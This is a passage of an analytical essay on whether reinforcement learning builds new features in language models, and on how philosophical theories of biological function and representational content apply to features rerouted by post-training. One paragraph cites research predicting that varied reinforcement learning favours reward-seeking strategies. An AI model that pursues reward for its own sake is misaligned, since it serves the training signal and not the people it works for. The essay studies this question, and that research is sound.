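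k⁺/n − k⁻/(G − n)

If a false shortcut appears in one of two successes and five of six failures, its rate in successes minus its rate in failures is 0.50 − 0.83 = −0.33, so training on both discourages it. Fine-tuning only on successes copies the shortcut along with the rest of the solution. Learning from wrong answers made little difference to forgetting in Shenfeld's experiments, but here it seems to matter for building valid new procedures.

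Abdulsalam and colleagues found a similar result when they trained Qwen3-4B to simplify logical circuits. Within 16 attempts, the trained model found valid compressed solutions that the starting model rarely produced in 1,024, and the shortcuts carried over to new variables. The researchers also cite ProRL, which argues that prolonged training on ordinary reasoning problems lets a model solve some problems that the base model doesn't solve even with extensive sampling.

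These results make it hard to argue that reinforcement learning only reorders solutions the base model could already reach in practice. But they are based on models' outputs, which don't show whether training built new features. A new shortcut could depend on a new internal feature, or on old features that training has connected in a new order. A model could also develop new features for problems it could already solve. Settling which of these happens would require comparing the networks' internals before and after the shortcuts appear.

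### Is long reinforcement learning still shallow?

Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues (2025) found in *Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* that reinforcement learning changed only 5–30% of a network's parameters, but much of this apparent sparsity reflects how computers store numbers. Models commonly use a format called bfloat16, and *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* (2026) explains that it rounds away any change smaller than about 1/256 of a weight. When Shenfeld and colleagues repeated their training with a more precise format, performance was identical but the apparent sparsity vanished.

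*The Path Not Taken* (Zhu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) used a measure that accounts for bfloat16 rounding and found that reinforcement learning left 36–92% of the stored weights unchanged, compared with 0.6–18.8% for supervised fine-tuning. Two reinforcement learning runs of more than 3,000 steps changed most of the weights, leaving 36% and 38% unchanged, while three other runs from the same starting model left 46–54% unchanged. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) likewise found that reinforcement learning alters more weights as training continues.

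The number of altered weights, however, is a poor guide to how much each one matters. Zhu and colleagues also found that reinforcement learning largely avoids the directions in each weight matrix that most affect its output, while supervised fine-tuning changes them more. The reinforcement learning result is consistent with a network that keeps its main features and adjusts many small connections between them.

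Reinforcement learning has become a much larger part of training. According to SemiAnalysis' *RL Environments and RL for Science*, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model as GPT-4o. Lorica's *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (2026), using OpenAI's data, reports that GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. *Post-Training Is the Moat* (2026), an article by the marketing company Digital Applied, reports that the developer Cursor used more compute on reinforcement learning for its Composer 1.5 model than had gone into pretraining the base model. Lambert's *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (2026) compares the resources now needed for frontier post-training with those needed for pretraining at the start of 2023. Few figures are public,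 and Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden* cautions that data on scaling reinforcement learning are limited.

The largest runs are therefore not "shallow" in the amount of compute they use. But a run can use a lot of compute and still change the model's internals only slightly, because reinforcement learning spends much of its compute on generating attempts, and a pass-or-fail reward gives at most one bit of information about each.

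The evidence on features comes from much smaller runs. Shi and colleagues made one pass over 47,000 problems, or about 370 batches. In the artificial grammar, merged steps became common only after thousands of iterations. Iterations in such different systems aren't equivalent, but a crosscoder trained early in that run would have had no merged steps to detect. Reinforcement learning may preserve most features for a few hundred steps, then build many new ones over the longer runs that now produce frontier models.

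## When does an old trait put to a new use gain a new function?

Organisms often use parts that evolved for other reasons, much as post-training may connect an old feature to a new behaviour. Biologists and philosophers have argued for decades about when such a use becomes a function. They disagree most about traits that selection preserves for a new use without changing them, and a rerouted feature is much like such a trait.

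### Feathers before flight

Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba introduced the term exaptation in a 1982 paper, *Exaptation*. An exaptation is a trait that benefits its owner in a role natural selection did not shape it for. Their simplified history of birds illustrates the idea, though few biologists still believe in its insect-catching stage. In it, feathers first evolved to keep small animals warm, then larger feathers on the arms helped to catch insects, and later those feathered arms made flight possible. On this account, the large arm feathers were an adaptation for catching insects and an exaptation for flight.

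Some exaptations began as traits with no use. The unfused joints in a young mammal's skull make birth easier, but Darwin pointed out that young birds and reptiles, which only have to climb out of a broken egg, have them too.

Gould and Vrba reserve the word "function" for what selection built a trait to do. A trait co-opted for a new use, which they call an exaptation, has only an "effect", however useful it is. If selection later modifies the trait for its new role, the modification is an adaptation and has a function. For example, the lopsided vanes of a flight feather have flight as their function, even if the basic feather does not. By this usage, a pretrained error feature in the invented network that now leads to "Wait" would have only a new effect, while the strengthened connection might have a new function.

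### Using, keeping and altering

An imaginary bird species evolved feathers for warmth. A storm blows one bird out of a tree, and its feathers slow the fall. This single use doesn't give the feathers a new function on any selected-effects account, because it doesn't explain why the birds have feathers. In a similar example from *Teleosemantics* (Papineau, 2016), an insect's camouflage delights a child, whose laughter scares away a hungry bird. The camouflage saves the insect, but not by performing its function.

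Suppose that falls are common and birds with ragged feathers die in them more often. Over many generations, selection keeps feathers in good order partly because they slow falls, without changing their form. Later still it lengthens them. Finally the climate warms, and for a very long time insulation makes no difference to survival. The accounts assign these functions:

| Stage | Gould and Vrba | Millikan (1984) | Godfrey-Smith (1994) |
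|---|---|---|---|
| First lucky fall | Warmth | Warmth | Warmth |
| Selection keeps the same feathers for gliding too | Warmth | Warmth and gliding | Warmth and gliding |
| Selection lengthens the feathers | Warmth; gliding for the added length | Warmth and gliding | Warmth and gliding |
| Warmth has long stopped mattering | Gliding for the added length | Warmth and gliding | Gliding |

Gould and Vrba differ from the selected-effects theorists on the second row. For Gould and Vrba, a trait's function is only what selection built it for, whereas selected-effects theorists also count what selection has kept it for.

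Selected-effects theorists disagree about the last row. Ruth Millikan's original definition requires that past performance of the function help explain why the item exists, however long ago that performance was. Warmth still helps explain why these birds have feathers, so it would still be a function. Peter Godfrey-Smith's modern-history theory avoids this result by identifying functions with the powers that explain why selection has recently maintained a trait. On this theory, flying is not a function of an emu's wings or a penguin's flippers.

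In 1993, Paul Griffiths proposed measuring "recent" by how fast an unused trait decays. By this measure, a trait has lost an old function if it has gone without serving it for so long that, given the mutation rate and population size, we would expect it to have started wasting away. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy raises a further difficulty. Selection needs variation, so if every bird has equally good feathers for a while, nothing is selected. New harmful mutations usually supply the variation, and selection removes them. For periods without variation, Peter Schwartz suggests that a trait keeps its function as long as it remains useful.

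These accounts were written with reproduction in mind, but synapses don't reproduce. Justin Garson argues that outlasting rivals can also count as selection. A developing brain forms more synapses than it keeps, and if a synapse survives because it carries a useful signal, then carrying that signal is its function. One objection is that hard pebbles on a beach outlast soft ones because they are hard, yet hardness is not their function. Garson replies that selection requires a population whose members affect one another's chances of lasting. Synapses do this by competing for limited resources, whereas one pebble's hardness doesn't affect how long another lasts.

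### The chameleon on a new background

Millikan also allows some items to have a function the first time they appear. Her example is a chameleon, whose skin contains a mechanism for matching whatever the animal is sitting on. On a patterned carpet unlike anything its ancestors encountered, the chameleon produces a new skin pattern, so no past effect of that pattern can explain it. But the mechanism has a long history of hiding chameleons by matching their surroundings. It gives the new pattern the derived function of hiding this chameleon on this carpet. If the skin turned green on a brown branch, the mechanism would have failed.

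Most activation vectors in a language model are new, because most prompts are new. On Millikan's theory, a new vector can still have a derived function if the function of the layers that produced it is to produce vectors that correspond to their inputs in a certain way. A vector that a researcher adds by steering has no derived function of this kind, because those layers did not produce it.

The first gliding bird's feathers do not derive a gliding function from the mechanism that grows them, because that mechanism does not have the function of producing gliders. But an animal's capacity to learn may have evolved to connect old abilities to new uses, in which case a learned habit could inherit a function from that capacity before the habit has ever benefited the animal. If gradient descent confers functions in the same way, it must first have a function of its own, which would presumably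 come from the people who designed it.

### Five theories of content

Millikan bases a representation's content on cooperation between its producer and its consumer. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive. Diving helped past beavers when there was danger at the place and time of the splash, so the splash represents danger at that place and time. More generally, the consumer can succeed in the way it historically did only if the signals in a family map onto states of the world according to some rule. A splash at a different time or place represents danger at that time or place. Likewise, the length and direction of a bee's waggle dance correspond to the distance and direction of nectar. The beavers also needed gravity and oxygen to survive, but these are present whether or not there is a splash, so defenders of the theory can exclude them from the splash's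 content.

In Papineau's version, if a consumer responds to representation R with behaviour B, and its purpose is to achieve end E, then R represents the condition C that ensures that B leads to E. Vervet monkeys look up when they hear one of their alarm calls, a response suited to eagles, so the call means "eagle" even if clouds and aeroplanes usually set it off. Such a bias towards false alarms can be useful. If missing an eagle does 1,000 times as much harm as a wasted glance, the monkeys benefit from calling whenever the chance of an eagle is above one in a thousand, and almost all calls could then be false.

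A behaviour serves many ends, and Papineau chooses among them by the most immediate effect that a component is supposed to have. The frog's prey-catching system is supposed to catch insects. It has not failed if the stomach cannot digest them, so the frog's signal means "flying insect" and not "source of nutrients". Consumers can also be purely internal. One part of the visual system may detect edges for another part that assembles objects, and the first part's signals represent edges because the second treats them as edges. Internal consumers matter for neural networks because most features affect the output only through later layers.

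Karen Neander explains what a state represents by the function of the system that produces it. On her account, a sensory system has the function of responding to certain causes, and its states represent those causes. When the system responds to a distant object by responding to light from that object, its state represents the object, because the system was selected to respond to the light as a means of responding to the object.

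Paul Pietroski's example of the kimu shows how far this takes Neander from Millikan and Papineau. The kimu are imaginary creatures with a mutation that makes them approach red things. They climb hills at dawn to see the sunrise, and the mutation spreads only because this keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valleys. Neander's theory implies that the state red things cause in a kimu represents red, while Millikan's and Papineau's imply that it represents something like "no snorf this way". Pietroski found theSecond implication absurd, since a kimu might happily walk up to a red flag in a crowd of snorf. Papineau replies that the intuition comes from imagining that kimu have general-purpose vision. If the state served many different behaviours, the condition that made all of them succeed might well be the presence of something red. If he is right, then on a consumer-based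 theory a feature with many uses may have different content from an otherwise identical feature with one.

For Fred Dretske, an internal state indicates a condition if, in the right circumstances, it occurs only when the condition holds. To leave room for error, he held that a state represents what it has the function of indicating, but he worried that this function might be indeterminate. Some marine bacteria contain tiny magnets that point them towards magnetic north and so down into oxygen-free mud. A bar magnet held above them leads them up to their deaths. The magnets have misrepresented if their function is to indicate oxygen-free mud, but not if it is to indicate magnetic north. In Dretske's later account, an indicator gains its function through learning. A jay that has been sick after eating a monarch butterfly stops eating butterflies that look like it. The jay's visual system could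 already detect the pattern, but learning gave that detector control over a movement because of what it indicated, and so gave it the function of indicating the pattern. Of the five theories, Dretske's comes closest to describing rerouting.

Nicholas Shea asks what explains a system's success at its tasks. An outcome counts as a task only if the system produces it in response to a range of inputs and across a range of conditions. A plant's closing of its flowers just about meets this requirement if changes in either temperature or light trigger it, but not if only temperature changes do. Some process must also have stabilised the outcome, such as natural selection, learning, or the outcome's contribution to the system's survival. An internal state represents a condition if it carries information about that condition, or corresponds to it structurally, and this relation explains how the system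 achieved those outcomes. Shea also accepts functions that come from deliberate design.

### Reinforcement learning as selection

All five theorists accept that learning can supply at least some functions, but they were thinking mainly of animals. Gradient descent differs from natural selection in two ways that could matter. It calculates the direction in which each weight should move, while mutations arise without regard to what would help. It also usually changes a single network instead of working on a population of variants.

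Reinforcement learning is more like natural selection than this contrast suggests. The sampled answers to a question vary at random with respect to the reward, and training makes the higher-reward ones more likely. In this sense the answers form a population, although a single network produces them.

The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which describes a model by the developer Reflection, applies an equation of the kind that biologists use for populations. Let π be the share of attempts that contain some behaviour, and let g be how far their rewards exceed those of the other attempts, in standard deviations within the group. Each attempt's credit is measured from the group average, so attempts with the behaviour have an average credit of (1 − π)g and the others −πg. Each kind of attempt changes its own weight in proportion to its frequency times its average credit. The behaviour's log-odds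 L therefore change at the rate

dL/dt ≈ 2κη g π(1 − π)

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. Behaviours with positive g spread, and those with negative g die out. The corresponding equation for reward is dR/dt = κησ_R, where σ_R is the standard deviation of reward within a group. When σ_R is zero, there is no variation to select from.

Reflection fitted the constant on one training run and used it to predict the gain in each reward component across 318 runs. The predictions correlated with the actual gains at 0.79, compared with 0.46 for predictions from the pass@k ceiling alone. The behaviour equation also predicted, from measurements taken before reinforcement learning began, whether an unwanted behaviour would spread or shrink under different reward functions.

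Training still differs from a biological population in how it treats rare variants. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* (2026) writes the standard replicator equation as

d ln xᵢ/dt = fᵢ − f̄

where xᵢ is the share of type i, fᵢ its fitness and f̄ the average fitness. With two types of fixed fitness, the log-odds change at the constant rate f₁ − f₂, however rare one type is. The Beam equation has an extra factor of π(1 − π), so a behaviour found in 1% of attempts gains log-odds about 25 times more slowly than an equally advantageous one found in half of them. A behaviour that never occurs cannot spread at all.

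For this reason, developers sometimes introduce a behaviour before selecting for it. Reflection wanted its model to decline factual questions that it could not answer, which the model rarely did at first. The developers fine-tuned it on examples, about two-thirds of which were refusals to guess, then used reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for a correct answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. Declining gives a higher average reward than answering when the chance of being right is below one half. Reinforcement learning taught the model when to answer without teaching it new facts. Of the test questions that the model declined at low reasoning effort, it answered 41% incorrectly at high effort before reinforcement learning and 12% afterwards.

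The model first learned to decline questions by imitation, and selection then adjusted when it declines. Declining scores higher than answering exactly when the answer would have been wrong, so on Papineau's theory, an internal state whose job is to trigger declining would represent something like "my answer would be wrong". When the model declines questions it has a 40% chance of getting right, that state would be false four times in ten, even in a perfectly trained model, for the same reason that vervets raise false alarms.

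### What the replicator equation leaves out

The fact that a process follows the replicator equation does not prove that it confers functions. *Bayesian Replicator Dynamics and the Inversion of Strict Dominance in Bimatrix Games* explains that the equation also describes trial-and-error learning and Bayesian updating, with a hypothesis's probability in place of a type's share of the population. A hypothesis does not acquire a function just by gaining probability. McGee, Kosterlitz and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency of information gain by natural selection*, treat evolution as a learning process in which a population gains information about its environment, and they checked their bounds on the efficiency of this gain against experiments with bacteria. Evolution and learning evidently share a good deal of mathematics, but a selected-effects theorist needs to know which effects caused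 a trait to spread.

Elliott Sober distinguished selection *of* a trait from selection *for* it. Suppose a model makes eight attempts at a problem. Four are careful and happen to use headings, and three of those succeed. The other four are careless and have no headings, and only one succeeds. Headings appear in three of the four successes and one of the four failures, so training makes them more common even though they contribute nothing to success. Training selects for care, so there is selection of headings but not for them. The quantity g in the Beam equation would be positive for both traits because it measures association with reward. It is therefore useful for prediction but not sufficient for attributing functions.

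Credit follows causes more closely inside the network. A training step multiplies an attempt's credit by how much a small change in each weight would affect the probability of the tokens written. A feature that accompanies the word "Wait" without influencing whether the model writes it gets no credit for it through its readout. The link from feature to token is therefore causal, but the link from token to reward is only a correlation across attempts. Establishing a function would require testing whether the tokens affect the reward, for example by removing the headings and seeing whether the answers get worse.

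Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij, Schindler and colleagues, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for measuring which pressures in reinforcement learning make a trait more common. They tested it on several models and training pipelines. The framework predicts that more varied training favours strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward, when the amount of compute stays the same.

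*Physics of RL* reaches a similar hypothesis with a toy model, in which enough variety can make up for a general strategy being rare at the start. The Beam equation roughly explains why. If a local habit appears in 10% of attempts in one environment, and an equally rewarding general habit appears in 0.1% of attempts in every environment, the general habit needs about 90 environments to receive the same total push. The mixture of tasks can therefore affect which trait acquires a function, even if the reward for each task stays the same.

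### Supervised training as selection

Imitation is harder to describe as selection because the network does not try out alternatives. In the invented network, the readout weight w changes by the same rule as under reinforcement learning, except that a demonstration supplies the next token and every demonstration gets equal credit. Suppose that w starts at zero, so the error feature has never affected the output. If an error comes just before "Wait" in a demonstration, w first grows because a slightly larger w *would* have improved the prediction, not because of any effect the connection has already had.

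Past effects matter more once training has to maintain the connection. If demonstrations continue with "Wait" after 88% of errors, the average push on w after an error is 0.88 − p, where p is the network's probability of "Wait". This push is zero at w = 3. Random differences between batches keep moving w away from 3, but training pushes it back up at 2.5, where p is 0.82, and back down at 3.5, where p is 0.92. The variants exist one after another instead of side by side, but training removes the worse ones because of what they do. This resembles the selection that maintains feathers by removing new mutations. A connection would then gain its function by being kept, as the imaginary bird's feathers did, not when training first created it.

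Defenders of training as selection can also argue that selection does not require blind variation. Dretske and Shea require only that a behaviour's consequences explain why learning stabilised it. An animal that corrects measured errors is still learning from feedback, even if its corrections are not random. This reply is convincing for reinforcement learning, where an answer has an outcome. In imitation, a prediction's only consequence is how well it matched the text, so any resulting function would have to concern matching text.

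Dairy farmers now choose bulls by using DNA to predict how much milk their daughters will give, before any daughters exist. A trait that spreads this way spreads because of its predicted effect, much as a weight changes in training because of the effect the gradient predicts. One could object that the trait gets its function from the farmer's intentions. That would be a problem for teleosemantics, which aims to explain how anything comes to be about something without assuming minds that already have intentions. But the farmer intends more milk, not any particular change in the cells of the udder. Developers likewise choose a loss or a reward and usually don't know which features will serve it, so their intentions don't explain the details.

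The third reply is about accumulation. Sober viewed natural selection as a filter that determines which variants survive but does not explain how they arise. Neander argued that over many rounds it does both, because each round changes which variants are likely to appear next. Training is cumulative in the same way. The transformer that Abdulsalam and colleagues trained on an artificial grammar became reliable at single steps before it began to merge them into shortcuts. Accumulation explains how training can build complex mechanisms, but it does not make an individual step less directed.

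The lack of a population matters most for Garson's version, but the network's own features may form one. Suppose that two features both become active after an error and either could drive "Wait". If neither is connected yet, the average push on each connection is 0.88 − 0.27 = 0.61. Once the first feature's connection has reached w = 2.5, the push on the second is only 0.06, because the first has reduced the remaining error. The features compete for credit as synapses compete for resources, whereas pebbles don't interact in this way.

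*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) also uses a definition based on influence rather than the number of copies. A cognitive pattern is a computation in the network that affects what the network does, and selection can raise or lower its influence on the probabilities of actions. A pattern can therefore spread within a single network without being copied.

It is still unclear where one pattern ends and the next begins. CarolusRenniusVitellius (2026), in *Slouching Towards Interpretability*, began by treating circuits, or groups of connected features, as units of selection, but came to think that this takes the hardest questions for granted. The predictions change with what one counts as a circuit and what one counts as its environment. The essay partially answers this by proposing to look for parts of the network that training strengthens and weakens together.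 Biologists have similar disagreements about genes and organisms and still attribute functions to hearts, so unclear boundaries don't necessarily prevent us from attributing functions. But even when there is good evidence that a behaviour was selected, unclear boundaries make it risky to attribute the behaviour's function to one of the many features that produce it.

### Features that survive by inertia

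A pretrained feature can also survive post-training without selection in its favour. Many training recipes include weight decay, which shrinks each weight slightly at every step unless gradients from the data offset the shrinkage. An unused weight loses a fraction of its size per step equal to the learning rate times the decay coefficient. Shi and colleagues used a learning rate of 10⁻⁶ for about 370 batches of reinforcement learning. Assuming one step per batch and a common coefficient of 0.1, an unused weight would shrink by less than 0.004% over the run and take about seven million steps to halve. By Griffiths's measure, this run is far too short for an unused feature to count as vestigial.

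Changes that training makes for other reasons can damage a feature much faster than decay does. If the feature helps earn reward, later steps will tend to repair it, which a modern-history theorist would call maintenance. Otherwise, the damage will remain. One could test for maintenance by weakening a feature partway through post-training and continuing the run. A feature that recovers because its new effect earns reward has a claim to a new function, even if it ends up with the same direction and activating inputs it had after pretraining.

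## When training stages are layered, which one fixes a feature's content?

Pretraining favours features that help predict text, while post-training favours features that help produce answers that people prefer or that a program marks correct. If a feature's content depends on what training selected it for, a feature that remains after both stages could keep its original content, gain a second, or end up with no definite content.

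Philosophers who debate whether anything inside a language model is about the world or only about text have mostly considered whole models. Applying their arguments to single features requires further argument, because a standard that training applies to a model's answers doesn't automatically apply to every feature that helps produce them.

### What pretraining can select for

Coelho Mollo and Millière set two requirements for an internal state to be about something in the world. It must carry information about that thing, and a selection process must have kept it because that information was useful. A model's internal states can meet the first requirement indirectly through text, since people who have seen fires write about them. The second is harder to meet in pretraining, where the loss depends only on how well the model predicts the next token.

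They argue that pretraining can sometimes meet it because tracking the world is efficient. Each situation can be described in many ways. Suppose a body of text contains 100 facts, each in 1,000 different wordings. A network could memorise all 100,000 sentences, or store 100 facts and 1,000 ways of wording them, which is 1,100 items. The saving grows with the number of wordings, so training should favour states that track the facts.

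Their main evidence is Othello-GPT, a transformer that Li and colleagues trained only to predict moves in transcripts of the board game Othello. Nanda and colleagues found directions in its activations that encode each square as "mine", "yours" or "empty". When they flipped a square from "yours" to "mine", the network's predictions changed to fit the altered board. The transcripts never describe the board, so training on prediction alone had produced states that track it. Coelho Mollo and Millière expect this to happen only in limited domains, because most text lacks Othello's fixed pieces and exact rules.

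Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, doubts that pretraining is even the right kind of process to fix content. A model trained on a sophisticated artificial language whose words refer to nothing would probably still predict the next token well and write convincing new text, although there would be no world for its states to be about.

The example shows that a model can predict well without states about the world, but not that a model trained on text about a real domain predicts this way. An explanation of Othello-GPT's success that left out the board would omit the directions that change its moves. For a model trained on general text, researchers would have to settle the question for each feature separately.

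### What preference tuning adds

Coelho Mollo and Millière are more confident about post-training. They imagine using DPO to train an instruction-following model on the choices of judges who always prefer the more truthful of two answers. Success then depends on facts about the world as well as on which words usually follow which. In a later post about the paper, they add that states that help the model give true answers persist through this training because the information they carry matters to success. A state can have the function of carrying such information and sometimes fail at it, so even a model that makes things up can have states about the world. Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same reasoning to helpfulness and harmlessness, which depend on what happens when somebody acts on an answer. For factual accuracy, they limit the claim to domains that the tuning emphasised.

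Grindrod objects that post-training is too marginal to decide whether a model's states have content, because pretraining already achieves so much. GPT-3 was a capable chatbot before fine-tuning, and it beat earlier fine-tuned models on a range of language tasks. We ask whether a model's states mean anything because its performance is impressive, so Grindrod thinks it would be strange if the answer depended on something that adds so little to that performance. Grindrod doesn't claim that a model must perform well to have content.

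Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that a training stage can add little ability and still set a new standard of correctness. In support, they note that many simple organisms have states with content, while a complex system could produce impressive output without having any such states.

This reply works even if post-training is as minor as Grindrod supposes. That premise is also weaker now, since fine-tuning contributes much more to what models can do than it once did. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (2026) adds that fine-tuning updates the same parameters that encode a model's knowledge and skills, so it produces a different model rather than adding a detachable filter to the old one.

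Grindrod thinks a model's outputs can be meaningful because its words belong to a language that already has meanings. This may be true of every sentence a model writes, but we can't infer from it what a feature inside the model represents.

The reply to Grindrod also has a gap when applied to individual features. Saying that a state persisted *because* of the information it carried implies that tuning would have weakened or altered the state if it had carried different information. A new standard for the model's answers doesn't guarantee that this causal claim holds for any particular feature.

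### If Poland moved its capital

Williams ties a model's standard of success to whatever stabilised its dispositions, so pretraining and post-training can set different standards. Suppose a model names Warsaw as the capital of Poland. The capital then moves to Kraków, but few people hear the news and nobody retrains the model. If the model has only been pretrained, its task is to predict likely text, and "Warsaw" is still a success because most people still write it. If human feedback has also tuned the model to give truthful answers, "Warsaw" is now a failure. The activations behind the answer could be the same in both cases.

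Williams argues that pretraining doesn't correct a false continuation if it is what people usually write, whereas human raters mark an answer down because it is false. Truth therefore helps explain the tuned model's dispositions.

This determines what counts as success, but not how a model achieves it. A pretrained model might track real capitals as a step towards predicting text, while a tuned model might rely on word statistics. Williams proposes testing this by editing the geometry of a model's activations to match one structure or the other more closely. The real relation links Australia to Canberra and Nigeria to Abuja, but word statistics may link them more strongly to Sydney and Lagos. If matching the real relation improves performance more, the model was using that relation. Researchers would need to score a pretrained model on the probability of its text and a tuned one on the truth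 of its answers, so the two tests could give different results for the same structure.

The closest experiment Williams discusses is from Chen, Gan and colleagues (2023), who pushed two models' activations away from the values that matched a city's true coordinates. The models became worse at naming the city's country. But neither model had been tuned with human feedback, so Williams's account implies that the experiment measured likely text rather than truth. The experiment also didn't compare this damage with the effect of disturbing the match to word statistics.

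If the tuning data contained no questions about capitals, only pretraining stabilised the disposition to answer "Warsaw". Williams assigns tasks to the whole model, so the answer would still be a failure, but the history that justifies the assignment doesn't include this disposition.

One could reply that tuning stabilised a more general disposition to answer factual questions truthfully. That would require a shared mechanism that carries the effect of tuning from the questions it covered to other questions. Du and colleagues made such a mechanism plausible by finding that a direction separating true from false statements transfers from base models to post-trained ones, but they didn't test whether tuning for accuracy works through that direction.

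### Facts and beliefs about facts

*Do LLMs Really Represent the World?* (ICML 2026) takes a different view of both stages, arguing that current models have trouble meeting the requirement for a history of selection. It concludes that features in pretrained models represent co-occurrence statistics, and that fine-tuning redirects representation towards human beliefs, as people express them in text and in their ratings of outputs. It argues that this doesn't rule out understanding, because understanding doesn't require states about the world.

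Suppose that during preference training, raters judge 100 factual answers and are right about 95 of them. In those 95 cases, rewarding agreement with the raters also rewards truth. In the other five, the reward goes to an answer the raters wrongly believe. Agreement with the raters therefore explains all 100 rewards, while truth explains only 95. Whether preference training makes a model's truth features track approval instead of truth is an open question.

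One argument that a feature's content is about the world is that raters' beliefs are mostly true because they respond to facts. Neander's theory allows a visual system to represent an object by responding to the light from it, and raters might play a role similar to that of the light. But the comparison is imperfect because raters can share a false belief for years, and training will reward the model for repeating it.

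The claim about beliefs is less convincing for rewards that a program computes. Whether 17 × 23 is 391 doesn't depend on what anyone believes. People may have written the answer key and made mistakes in it, but their beliefs no longer decide each reward. A model that goes through preference tuning and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) may therefore have been trained to three standards: likely text, human approval and correct answers.

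Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'?*, argues that even good ratings don't connect a model to the world. A frog's detector has to cope with the same world that it represents. A language model is trained to produce text that satisfies raters, and only the raters are connected to the world. Cojocariu imagines settlers who take an Earth-trained model to Mars. They soon use "outside" differently, because outside is now a lethal vacuum, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air, and will until someone trains it on text the settlers have written.

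The example shows that the model's states can be badly out of date, but they can still be about the world. In Williams's story, the people who still think Warsaw is the capital are mistaken about Poland, which is possible only because their belief is about Poland. Cojocariu needs the further premise that content requires direct contact with its subject. Grindrod gives a reason to doubt this premise, since we can think about Aristotle even though we know of him only through texts and testimony.

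### Five verdicts on the "Wait" feature

The invented error feature illustrates the disagreement. In this example, pretraining kept the feature because it helped to predict corrections, and reinforcement learning on checkable answers then rerouted it so that it leads the model to output "Wait".

None of the five theorists discusses this feature, so the verdicts below are applications of their theories, not their own statements:

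| Theory | Content after pretraining | Content after reinforcement learning | What the later stage changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan | "A correction is coming in this text" | The same, plus "going back here would prevent a wrong answer" | It adds a content |
| Papineau | "A correction is coming in this text" | "Going back here would prevent a wrong answer", unless older uses still matter | It can replace the content |
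| Neander | "There is an error in this step" | The same | Nothing, while the same inputs activate the feature |
| Dretske | None, or "there is an error in this step" if the feature already had a job | "There is an error in this step" | It may give the feature its first function |
| Shea | Whatever condition explains good predictions | Whatever condition explains right answers, probably an error | It changes the task, and perhaps the content |

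Papineau's theory gives the later stage the most power over a feature's content. As with the vervets' alarm calls, Papineau would determine the content from the response and its purpose. If the response is "Wait" and its purpose is to reach a right answer, the feature represents the circumstance in which going back would lead to a right answer. A change in readout can therefore change the content even if the feature's detector stays the same.

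The content can move only so far in this way. Reinforcement learning strengthens the connection to "Wait" only if the feature is already active when going back tends to help, so the new content must be something the feature already correlated with. The old and new contents therefore overlap heavily, and it is rarely possible to tell from transcripts alone which one a feature has.

On Neander's theory, the feature has the same content before and after post-training, because the layers that produce it still have the function of responding to errors, though selection may now preserve that response for a new reason. Ward and colleagues lean towards this view when they suggest that their backtracking direction represents some abstract concept that the base and reasoning models use differently. A consumer theorist would dispute that the concept stays fixed when its use changes.

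Dretske's theory gives the error feature the same content as Neander's but may place the origin of that content at a different training stage. If the feature's weak pretrained connection to "Wait" was an accident, the feature first gained control over behaviour in post-training, and so acquired its function then. Dretske's theory is a poorer fit for the direction that Ward and colleagues found, because that direction is active across most of the reasoning text and is therefore hard to tie to any single condition.

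How often a feature is wrong depends on which content we assign to it. Suppose the error feature is active 100 times, there is an error in 90 of those cases, and in 60 of those 90 the error would have led to a wrong answer. The feature is right 90 times if its content is "there is an error in this step", but 60 times if its content is "going back here would prevent a wrong answer".

The third candidate for the feature's content is "a correction is coming in this text". "Wait" followed an error 29% of the time in the pretrained network and does so 88% of the time in the rerouted one, because the feature now causes the correction it used to predict. If the feature still had this content, post-training would, strangely, have made it far more accurate without improving its ability to detect anything.

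The English descriptions of all these contents are also approximate. Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest that a model's unusual training could give its states contents that match no human concept. For example, a feature might respond to a mixture of errors, uncertainty and unusual wording that has no name but was useful for prediction.

### Features that post-training left alone

A feature that post-training leaves completely unchanged, along with its readout, is harder to interpret than the error feature, which at least gained a stronger connection. The unchanged feature might have survived because it was useful for the new task or because it was irrelevant to it, and the weights look the same in both cases.

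Garson holds in *A Generalized Selected Effects Theory of Function* that a trait has a function only if its activity contributed to its bearer's differential reproduction or retention within a population, where differential retention means outlasting rivals. Roloff writes in *The Indispensability of Relational, Adapted, and Derived Proper Functions* that Garson proposed this broader theory partly to cover behaviour learned by conditioning. A feature that survives only because nothing disturbed it has no function on this account, because its activity didn't contribute to its survival.

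The gradient, which determines how training changes each weight, doesn't distinguish the cases by itself. In the invented network, if 88% of demonstrations continue with "Wait" after an error, the average push on w is zero at w = 3. The individual pushes cancel, because 88% of demonstrations push w up by 0.12 and the other 12% push it down by 0.88. The average would also be zero if the post-training data contained no errors, but then each individual push would be zero too.

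Four situations with a zero average therefore look different on closer inspection:

| Why the average push is zero | Pushes from single examples | If a researcher weakens the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing in the new task reads the feature | Zero | Nothing happens |
| The inputs that activate it never occur in the new data | Zero | Nothing happens on that data |
| The feature already gives the right predictions | Up and down, cancelling out | Predictions get worse, and training repairs it |
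| Every attempt in reinforcement learning already succeeds | Zero | Some attempts may fail, and training then starts to repair it |

In the third situation, suppose a researcher reduces the feature's strength after an error from 1 to 0.8. This lowers the probability of "Wait" from 0.88 to 0.80. The average push on the feature's strength becomes w(0.88 − 0.80), or about 0.24, so training restores the strength. Training corrects small disturbances in an ordinary run the same way, and a modern-history theorist would count this as maintenance.

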